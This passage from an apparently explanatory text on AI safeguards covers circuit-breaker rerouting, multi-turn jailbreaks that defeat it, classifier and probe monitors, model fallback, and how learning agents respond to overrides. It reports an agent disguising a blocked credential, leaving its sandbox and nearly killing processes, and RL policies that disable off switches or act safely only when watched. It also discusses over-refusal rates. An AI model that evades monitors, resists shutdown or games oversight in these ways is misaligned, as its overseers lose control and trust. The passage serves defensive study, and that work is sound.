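The method also uses two sets of examples. For the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled the test questions. The set to preserve contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

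Both copies read the same text. On harmful text, training reduces the rerouting loss:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

Here h_old is the frozen copy's activation, h_new is the adapted copy's, and cos is their cosine similarity. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles (orthogonal), and the maximum keeps training from pushing them any further apart. On text to be preserved, training reduces the retain loss, which is the distance between the two activations:

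L_retain = ‖h_old − h_new‖

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_reroute + α(t/2T) × L_retain

where α is a constant that the builder chooses. At the start, the rerouting loss has weight α and the retain loss has weight zero. By the end, each has weight α/2. Training therefore concentrates first on breaking the harmful states, then increasingly on keeping everything else intact.

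Suppose each activation has two numbers and α is 10. On a harmful example, the frozen copy's activation is (3, 4) and the adapted copy's is (4, 3), so their cosine similarity is 0.96. On a harmless example, the activations are (1, 2) and (1, 2.5), which are 0.5 apart. With the starting loss weights, the total loss is 10 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.5 = 9.6. With the final loss weights, it is 5 × 0.96 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.3. If training moves the harmful activation to (4, −3), the rerouting loss falls to zero.

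Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of both of their main test models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU. The finished model needs no extra computation when it runs.

Llama-3 already refused most plain harmful requests, so its activations on such a request may represent a refusal instead of a harmful answer, in which case training would reroute the wrong states. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that contained only the harmful answer, without the request. This lowered average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5% across six attacks. They also added refusals to the examples whose representations training preserves. Without those refusals, attack success fell to 0.6%, but the model became less capable.

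One alternative was to push every harmful state toward the same fixed random direction. This failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral it cut attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the orthogonal target. However, the model scored 7.1 instead of 7.5 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction following.

### What happens when it trips

Under attack, a rerouted model often begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before producing anything useful. In some tests, the activations changed earlier, while the model was still processing an opening that the attacker had written for its answer.

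Meaningless text is a poor fallback when a request was harmless, because it gives the user no reason and may look like a software fault. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect the rerouted states, so that the system could stop the output and show an explanation.

When rerouting breaks an agent's output, the output will often fail to form a valid tool call, so nothing happens. Constrained decoding could remove this accidental protection, because the grammar would force the broken output into a valid call, perhaps with arbitrary arguments. A builder who uses both rerouting and constrained decoding should test them together.

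### The results from 2024

The table shows the main results. Attack success is averaged over nine kinds of attack and harmful requests with no attack. The last column is R2D2, an existing version of Mistral trained against one attack.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Mistral-7B, trained against an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% | 31.7% |
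| Success of the most effective attack | 91.2% | 9.6% | 95.0% | 23.3% | 68.7% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |
| Average on six knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmless real chats refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 10.6% |

These results were striking for 2024. Rerouting protected Mistral better on average than training against an attack did, even though it used no examples of the attacks, and it did much less damage to the model's abilities. But rerouting also made Llama-3 fail to answer more harmless requests. The last row shows an increase from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 requests from real conversations. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

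Zou and colleagues also tested tool use, after adding harmful and harmless function calls to the training data. They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions such as fraud and harassment, and supplied the tools to carry them out. Llama-3-8B complied with 58 requests before rerouting and 8 after. When its replies were forced to begin with a function name, it complied with 82 before and 14 after. Using a prompt instruction to avoid harmful actions instead helped much less, leaving 29 harmful calls without forcing and 78 with it. The rerouted model's score on a standard function-calling benchmark rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

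Unlike an action filter, rerouting does not require a rule for each harmful action, but it does not guarantee that any particular one will be prevented. Fourteen harmful calls in 100 would be far too many for an agent that can move money, so the refund limit from the earlier example would still need a filter.

### Is the protection independent of the attack?

Builders can train this defence without listing possible attacks, but they must list the harms it should cover. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong in the category a model had trained on. In other categories, it depended largely on how similar they were to the training data. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities in general, transferred better to other categories than training on narrow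 ones, such as cybercrime. The choice of training category mattered less for Mistral. Builders should therefore include examples of every harm that matters.

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker approaches the harmful subject gradually over several messages, none of which has to look dangerous on its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, ran an automated attack of this kind on the rerouted Llama-3-8B. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than on the original model.

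The figure is approximate because the language models that scored the attempts didn't always apply the intended definition of success. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated five successful attacks by hand to confirm them. Even if the models overcounted successes, the rate is far above the 3.8% average for single-turn tests.

Their explanation casts doubt on the method's premise. As the conversation went on, the activations for the model's replies moved toward the region that harmless replies occupy in single-turn conversations. The same kind of harmful content could therefore come from different internal states depending on what preceded it, and training had rerouted only the states that appear when someone asks for the content outright. The detailed analysis covers only five attacks on one model, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive.

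In a larger study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found that signs of harm don't disappear in long conversations. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under three multi-turn attack methods. They measured activations at the end of the user's messages, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's replies. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they progressed, particularly in the middle and later layers. But the direction that separated them varied with the attack method, and a direction learned from single requests was less reliable.

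Both findings would be true if a model represents gradual attacks and blunt requests as harmful in different ways. A defence might then work if its training included enough long conversations. Husieva and Alvarez measured representations but didn't test any defence, so their study doesn't show whether this would work.

Researchers who designed stronger tests specifically for this defence have also found much higher failure rates than the original paper did.

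### Adding conversations and restoring harmless answers

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added multi-turn attacks and harmful replies to the training data. This made the model more resistant to multi-turn attacks, but it also started refusing many harmless requests. They then tried two ways to reduce those refusals.

The first was to add borderline examples to the set to be preserved. These are requests that mention a dangerous subject but are harmless, such as a question about what an illegal drug does to the body. The second was a new loss. Rerouted models tend to treat harmful requests as requests to refuse, because training preserves the states for refusals. Lu, Liu and colleagues therefore push the states for refusals to be orthogonal to the states for helpful answers to borderline questions:

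L_separate = max(0, cos(h_refusal, h_borderline))

If the activation for a refusal is (2, 1) and the activation for a helpful answer about the drug's effects is (1, 1), their cosine similarity is about 0.95, so a model could easily fail to separate them. Moving the refusal to (1, −1) reduces the similarity to zero.

These are the results as they added each part for Qwen2.5-7B. The averages weight each attack and each test set equally.

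| Training | Success of the attack that worked best on the original model | Average success of three multi-turn attacks | Harmless requests refused, average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| Rerouting with single-turn harms | 63.0% | 34.8% | 12.4% |
| Multi-turn harms added | 15.5% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| Borderline examples added | 15.5% | 12.8% | 19.4% |
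| Separation loss added (X-Boundary) | 17.5% | 13.7% | 11.9% |

Single-turn training gave some protection against all three attacks in long conversations, but it was weak against the most effective one. Training on multi-turn data closed most of that gap but nearly quadrupled the original rate of wrongful refusals. The full method removed most of these refusals, with slightly less protection.

The same problem appeared on Llama-3-8B, where rerouting with multi-turn data raised refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 8% to 36%. X-Boundary brought the rate back to 8%. It only partly reversed the increase on another set, PHTest, where the original model refused 13.7% of requests, the rerouted model 52%, and the X-Boundary model 28.7%.

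These rates are much higher than the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues reported, partly because the test sets consist of requests chosen to provoke mistakes and partly because of the extra training data. General benchmarks didn't reveal the problem, since scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed on Qwen2.5-7B.

Rerouting also transferred poorly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, rerouting reduced compliance with ordinary harmful requests only from 55.4% to 52.8%, while X-Boundary reduced it to 13.3%. The most effective multi-turn attack on that model succeeded 83.5% of the time without either defense, 77.5% with rerouting and 34.0% with X-Boundary.

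Lu, Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have differently arranged representations, but they didn't establish the cause. Their largest test model had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how rerouting would perform on a much larger commercial model.

### Giving harmful states somewhere to go

The original loss tells training where harmful states must not be, but not where they should go. Several later methods choose a destination.

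In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) push harmful states away from their original positions and make them resemble one another. They expect the similarity to produce consistent refusals rather than random text, because a safe model usually refuses harmful requests in similar words. The loss also keeps the model's token probabilities on safe text close to the original ones. They report attack success rates up to 95% lower than those of the original models. This is a relative reduction, so even in the best case, an attack that worked 60% of the time would still work 3% of the time.

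Unlike the orthogonal target, their loss rewards distance, which has no upper limit, so training can keep pushing harmful states outward indefinitely. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, say that this makes the method hard to train and that builders have to choose carefully when to stop.

Their own method uses relative distances. For each harmful state, the loss is

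L = max(0, d_group − d_old + m)

where d_group is the distance to the average of the new harmful states, d_old is the distance to the state's original position, and m is a margin. Suppose a state is 3 units from the group average and 5 from its old position, and the margin is 4. The loss is 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. Once the state is at least 4 units closer to the group than to its old position, the loss is zero and this part of the training stops pushing. A second loss of the same form keeps harmless states near their original positions and away from the harmful group.

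Simko and colleagues also make the training examples harder. A model that already refuses plain requests may produce only its easiest harmful states during training. They therefore insert a small network between two randomly chosen neighbouring layers and train it to provoke harmful answers. The defence then trains on the resulting states, and the inserted network keeps adapting as the model changes.

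On Llama-3-8B, attacks on the model's internal inputs reportedly succeeded 5% of the time, down from 29% with earlier defences of this type. The rate for one recent text-only attack fell from 14% to zero. The first kind of attack needs access to the model's internals, so it matters most for released weights.

They also point out that the score may overstate how useful a successful attack on a rerouted model is. In one test, a judge counted many answers as harmful, but the text often broke down into stuttering partway through. As with steering, an evaluation has to check for broken text as well as harm.

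These methods have not eliminated wrongful refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes a method designed to reduce them. It was tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On one of them, attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time on average, and the model refused 21.0% of harmless requests. The refusal rate was 6.8% on one test set and about 28% on each of the other two, so the choice of test set can greatly change how often a defence appears to cause wrongful refusals.

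In *TraceRouter++*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether changing states at a few chosen places is enough. They argue that harmful content travels through the layers along several routes, so it can reappear after a defence blocks one of them. Their method looks for the layer where the model first reacts strongly to harmful wording and separates that layer's activations into distinct features. It then switches features off one at a time to find which later activations depend on them. It shifts the values along those routes toward values typical of safe text and leaves the other values at that point unchanged. This gentler adjustment is meant to reduce damage to harmless answers that share some of the same routes. They report better results than the methods they compared it with, on both language models and models that handle images.

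### Removed or only gated

Zou and colleagues describe their method as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, but later evidence suggests that the ability remains and the adapter blocks access to it.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested this with password-locked models, which have learned to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform near chance. Researchers know the size of the hidden ability because they can measure accuracy with and without the password.

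Setting a few activations in an ordinary password-locked model to their unlocked values recovered 99% of the missing accuracy. Le and colleagues then added rerouting to the lock, so that activations were disrupted when the password was absent. The same edit now left accuracy slightly below the locked level. More elaborate fixed edits recovered at most 2% of the missing accuracy, and fine-tuning at most 19%. They attribute this to the adapter acting again on every pass through the model, so that later layers undo earlier corrections.

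The ability was still there, however. With the password, accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the original, and removing the adapter restored the ordinary locked model. Le and colleagues call the capability "gated, not destroyed". The experiment favoured that result because the model had to keep answering correctly when it received the password, and so had to retain the knowledge. Ordinary rerouting has no such requirement, but it also leaves the original weights unchanged underneath the adapter, so removing the adapter must restore the earlier model there too.

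The gate was also less robust on a second model, which Hofstätter and colleagues had released for experiments of this kind. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the missing accuracy when Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and actual recovery was 35%. Scoring only a single token can therefore make a rerouted model look much more vulnerable than it is.

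Whether the gate is enough depends on who holds the weights. Customers of a hosted model can't remove the adapter, just as they can't remove a steering vector. An attacker may still find a prompt that avoids the adapter.

The protection is much weaker when the weights are released. If the developer publishes the adapter as a separate file, users can leave it out. Merging it into the weights doesn't help when the original model is already public, as Llama-3-8B was, because users can run that one instead. Rerouting can restrict the owner of a copy only if no unprotected version is available and the rerouting survives further training. The 19% limit on fine-tuning is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of artificial lock and is weak evidence of what a determined person with more data and computing power could do.

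A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without filtering. The strong filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from the final phase. The most tamper-resistant version combined this filter with circuit breaking and with latent adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately disturbed activations. Filtering leaves less dangerous knowledge in the model for anyone to recover, but the developer has to decide what to exclude before training begins, whereas rerouting took Zou and colleagues 20 minutes on a finished model.

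## Stopping or handing over when a detector fires

An electrical circuit breaker opens the circuit when the current gets too high. The closest equivalent for a trained policy is a detector that scores the policy's text or actions and fires when a score crosses a threshold. The surrounding system then stops the run, substitutes a refusal, calls a person or passes the request to another model. Unlike rerouting, this doesn't change the policy's weights.

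### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a detector gives four harmful answers scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, and four harmless answers scores of 0.70, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold separates all the harmful answers from the harmless ones, because one harmless answer scores higher than two of the harmful ones. Moving the threshold only trades false alarms for missed harmful answers, or the reverse. To reduce both, the builder needs a better detector.

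Most systems show an answer to the user as the model writes it, so the detector has to run at every token, and one high score ends the answer. If each token of a harmless answer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the detector, independently of the others, a 2,000-token answer would have about a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked.

### Probes compared with rerouting

Zou and colleagues tested this design against their own rerouting method. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small two-layer neural network, on the same harmful and harmless examples as for rerouting. Each probe read the activations for every token of the answer, and if it flagged any token, the system stopped the model and returned a refusal.

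They set the probes' thresholds so that the probes and rerouting wrongly refused about the same share of real conversations.

| | No added defence | Linear probe | Small neural probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: harmless chats refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3-8B: average attack success | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B: harmless chats refused | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
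| Mistral-7B: average attack success | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |

The averages cover plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. Rerouting did best overall, but the probes achieved most of the same reduction. On Mistral, the neural probe beat rerouting against two of the four attacks.

The attackers did not know about the probe, so none of them tried to evade it. The results therefore probably overstate how well a probe would withstand an attacker who had studied it. Zou and colleagues suggest using both methods together, which would give an attacker two different mechanisms to defeat.

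### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built a larger version of this design to protect its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was meant to stop universal jailbreaks. These are single strategies that obtain detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical weapons. The detectors are two separate language models, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer as it is generated.

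Both classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and software adds translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak styles. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain.

At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training uses each token's own estimate at first, and later the highest estimate so far. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest at the third token is still 0.7. This matches how the classifier works in use, since a system with a threshold of 0.6 would have stopped at the second token.

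Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for deployment.

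One report appeared to succeed, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Builders therefore need to test the stopping mechanism as well as the detector.

A later version was much more practical. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. Sharma and colleagues set the two classifiers' thresholds by trying many pairs of values and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false blocks. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations.

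The human testers never attacked this version directly. The thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38% refusal increase therefore describe two different systems.

### A probe in front of a classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the original output classifier missed disguised answers that made sense only alongside the user's request, because it checked answers without the request. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange. This made serious vulnerabilities rarer but took 50% more compute.

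To reduce computation, they put a linear probe in front of the classifier. The probe reads activations that the protected model has already computed, from every layer. By their estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same saving as central to proposals for detecting misuse with little compute. It also cites studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier than classifiers that read text.

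A probe that judges each token separately is prone to isolated spikes, so Cunningham and colleagues average its raw scores over 16 tokens during training. Suppose 15 tokens score −2, which indicates harmless text, and one scores +8. The average is (15 × −2 + 8) / 16, or about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. The +8 alone would give a probability above 99.9%. In use, the software instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

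As in Claude Code's auto mode, anything the first stage flags gets a second check, so the probe's threshold can be low. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, so with a final threshold of zero the answer would continue. Combining the scores works better than using either alone, partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

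Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused if its decisions had been enforced.

The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained substantial answers to more than five of the target questions.

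| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

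The clearest gain is that the last design uses less compute. It also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are very small. If it had been as vulnerable as the first design, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The two-classifier design refused slightly less traffic without the probe than with it.

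Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design, and no single attack got the model to answer all eight target questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. No single attack in the paid programme did this against the two-classifier design either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Handing the request to another model

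Refusing a flagged request leaves a user who asked for something harmless without help. A less capable model can often still help, and can do so safely if it lacks the dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. At launch in June 2026, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

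A fallback makes false blocks less disruptive, so a builder can set a more cautious threshold. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were almost certainly harmless. By August, a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The developers had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous content but gives no miss rate, so it is unknown whether it misses more than the old one did.

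A more capable model can also justify more caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because of the model's stronger hacking abilities. Even so, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5's did at launch.

The right fallback depends on the subject of the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 hands risky biology requests to Opus 5 and risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. It blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document that an agent opens can trigger a switch even if the user's request was harmless. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to another model.

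A handover should be visible. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Fable 5 at first silently altered its answers when it detected possible distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback. However, attackers may find a visible safeguard easier to probe.

Even a visible fallback complicates measurement, because a test may score a mixture of two models. Some published Claude results therefore carry the label "with fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The loss in capability looks modest here, but the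 diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the same article reports a fall from 93.18% to 55.56%. A builder who wants to know how much a fallback lowers performance has to measure it on the product's own tasks.

### Watching a sequence of actions

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked for long periods inside the company. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a scanner blocked its attempt to use a credential, the model disguised the credential and tried again.

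OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far in the run (its trajectory). The monitor checks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and may let the work continue. A false alarm therefore delays the agent but doesn't force it to start again.

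To test the monitor and the other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. The evidence is hard to weigh because OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end. It did no damage only because it happened to time out.

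OpenAI restored limited access and says it has since seen no serious circumvention. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has been tuning them to interrupt less often.

### What a stop leaves behind

A user can ignore a chatbot's unfinished answer, but stopping an agent can leave a change to the world unfinished. Suppose the shop's agent has to pay a customer $450, mark the order as refunded and send a confirmation. If a detector stops it just after the payment, the order still looks unrefunded, and the next agent to open it may pay again. Marking the order as refunded before paying doesn't solve this, because a stop between the two steps leaves a record of a refund that never happened.

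Within one database, the usual solution is a transaction, which makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. If the agent stops partway, the database rolls back to its state before the group began. But a database can't roll back a bank payment or an email. The harness can attach a unique identifier to a payment so that the payment system ignores a repeated request. The harness should also log completed steps and, where possible, leave irreversible ones until last.

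Undoing an action may not undo its consequences. In another incident that OpenAI describes, the long-running model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it got out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it.

A handover in the middle of an answer can also disrupt tool calls. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that a stop can cut a tool call in half, leaving text that no program can parse. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to drop any call to their own tools that the first model wrote before the handover. In streaming mode, the fallback model continues from the partial text without those calls in its context. A harness should therefore wait for the response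 to end before running any calls to the developer's tools. Otherwise, it might issue a refund that the fallback model has no record of, and that model might issue another.

The harness also has to detect the stop. Anthropic's interface returns a refusal as a normal response with a special label, so a program that checks only for errors could treat the task as finished. Sending the same conversation back to the same model usually produces another refusal, because the flagged text is still there. If several agents work together, only the one that received the refusal moves to the fallback model. The others keep running and may wait for a result that never arrives.

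Where rollback isn't possible, the system needs a safe state it can stay in until somebody decides what to do. Cutting the power to a robot arm holding an open bag could cause a spill, so the fallback might be to lower the bag onto the table first. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that on its managed service for software agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. That stops the model, but a job it already started on another server could keep running. The builder needs a separate cleanup program that can end such jobs, release locked files and withdraw temporary permissions without the model's help.

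## How a policy responds to being overridden

An override blocks an action and also affects what the policy does next. A policy that is still learning adjusts to the rewards that follow a correction, and a language-model agent reads the refusal and proposes something else. Either can learn to propose fewer forbidden actions or find a way around the override.

### Crediting a corrected action

Suppose the hot-water tank holds 95 litres with its valve closed, and a policy in training proposes opening the valve. The shield keeps it closed, and the environment returns a reward. The training software then needs a rule for what to record for the proposal.

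Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to assign a reward to "open" when the shield keeps the valve closed instead. The first gives "open" a negative reward, so that the policy learns not to propose it in that state. The second gives "open" the same reward that was earned by keeping the valve closed. In both cases, the policy also learns from the action the shield carried out.

Under the second option, proposing "open" or "close" at 95 litres leads to the same result, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer the safe proposal. A penalty discourages the unsafe proposal but doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop making it. The policy may rarely visit some states in training, and a neural network's estimate for one state can shift when training changes its estimate for another. The shield therefore has to stay on after training under either option.

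Standard learning algorithms can still converge under a shield if the shield behaves consistently. When several safe replacements exist, it has to choose among them with fixed probabilities. The policy may also need the shield's state as an input. One second after the valve opens, the tank's shield forces it to stay open, but it no longer does so after three seconds. If the policy receives only the water level, the same proposal will seem to have different effects at different times.

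### Policies that ignore an override and policies that avoid it

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover overrides. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the policy is π. A shield sets this probability to zero for every action it blocks. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects a network's activations before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the policy chooses an action without observing whether the override will change it.

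Whether a policy learns to avoid the override depends on how the learning algorithm values actions. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate toward

R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over all actions a′. The maximum assumes that the policy will be free to take the best action in the next state. An override can make this false, but nothing in the formula corrects for it. Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best if the override didn't exist.

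Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would have chosen, so it also ignores the override. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the environment received, so its estimates include the effect of future interruptions. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, account for every effect of the override.

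Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal through a corridor or by a detour. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and taking the detour subtracts 2. A supervisor in the corridor stops the robot half the time, which ends the run with a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted.

| Learning algorithm | Value of the corridor | Value of the detour | Route chosen | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
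| Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 8 | Corridor | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies | 5 | 8 | Detour | 8 |

Q-learning records the interrupted steps under "stop", so it learns the value of "go" only from steps where the robot continued and reached the goal. Empirical Sarsa averages the two outcomes, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot accepts a penalty of 2 to avoid its supervisor. The calculation would be the same if the penalty were for disabling an off switch.

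The result for Q-learning holds only if the software records the action that the environment received. If it records "go" even when the supervisor stopped the robot, the corridor looks unreliable, so Q-learning values "go" at 5 and takes the detour too. Attributing the result of a shield's correction to the action the policy proposed creates the same incentive to avoid the override. A builder who doesn't want a policy to learn this avoidance should therefore record executed actions and use an algorithm that ignores modifications, although the policy will then keep proposing actions that get overridden.

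Permanent blocks violate a condition of the convergence proof, which requires every action to be executed repeatedly in every state. If a shield always blocks an action, the algorithm never gets evidence about it, and the action's estimated value stays where it started. If that value is high, the policy could propose the action indefinitely.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) reached a narrower version of these results. As Langlois and Everitt summarise it, the paper studied interruptions that temporarily replace the policy with a fixed alternative. Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa, "Safe Sarsa", ignored the interruptions, but ordinary Sarsa did not.

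Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in small simulated environments. In one, a supervisor could stop the policy unless it first disabled its off switch. Policies from Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those from Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. The results reversed in an environment where drinking whisky earned a small reward but made many later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa produced policies that drank it, because these algorithms ignore modifications to the policy's actions, including the randomness caused by the whisky.

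A third environment had a flaw in its reward. Doing a real task properly earned 2, and exploiting the flaw earned 3. Before the real task, a supervisor ran the policy in a simulation and, if it exploited the flaw there, aborted the real task for a reward of −3. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs:

- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw in both settings and triggered the abort.
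- Empirical Sarsa chose to work in the simulation, where exploiting the flaw earned only 1 but nobody intervened.
- Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the first result may be the best for a developer, despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a policy learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter. Their proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, so they are only a guide to how large neural networks will behave.

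### Masking, replacement and projection

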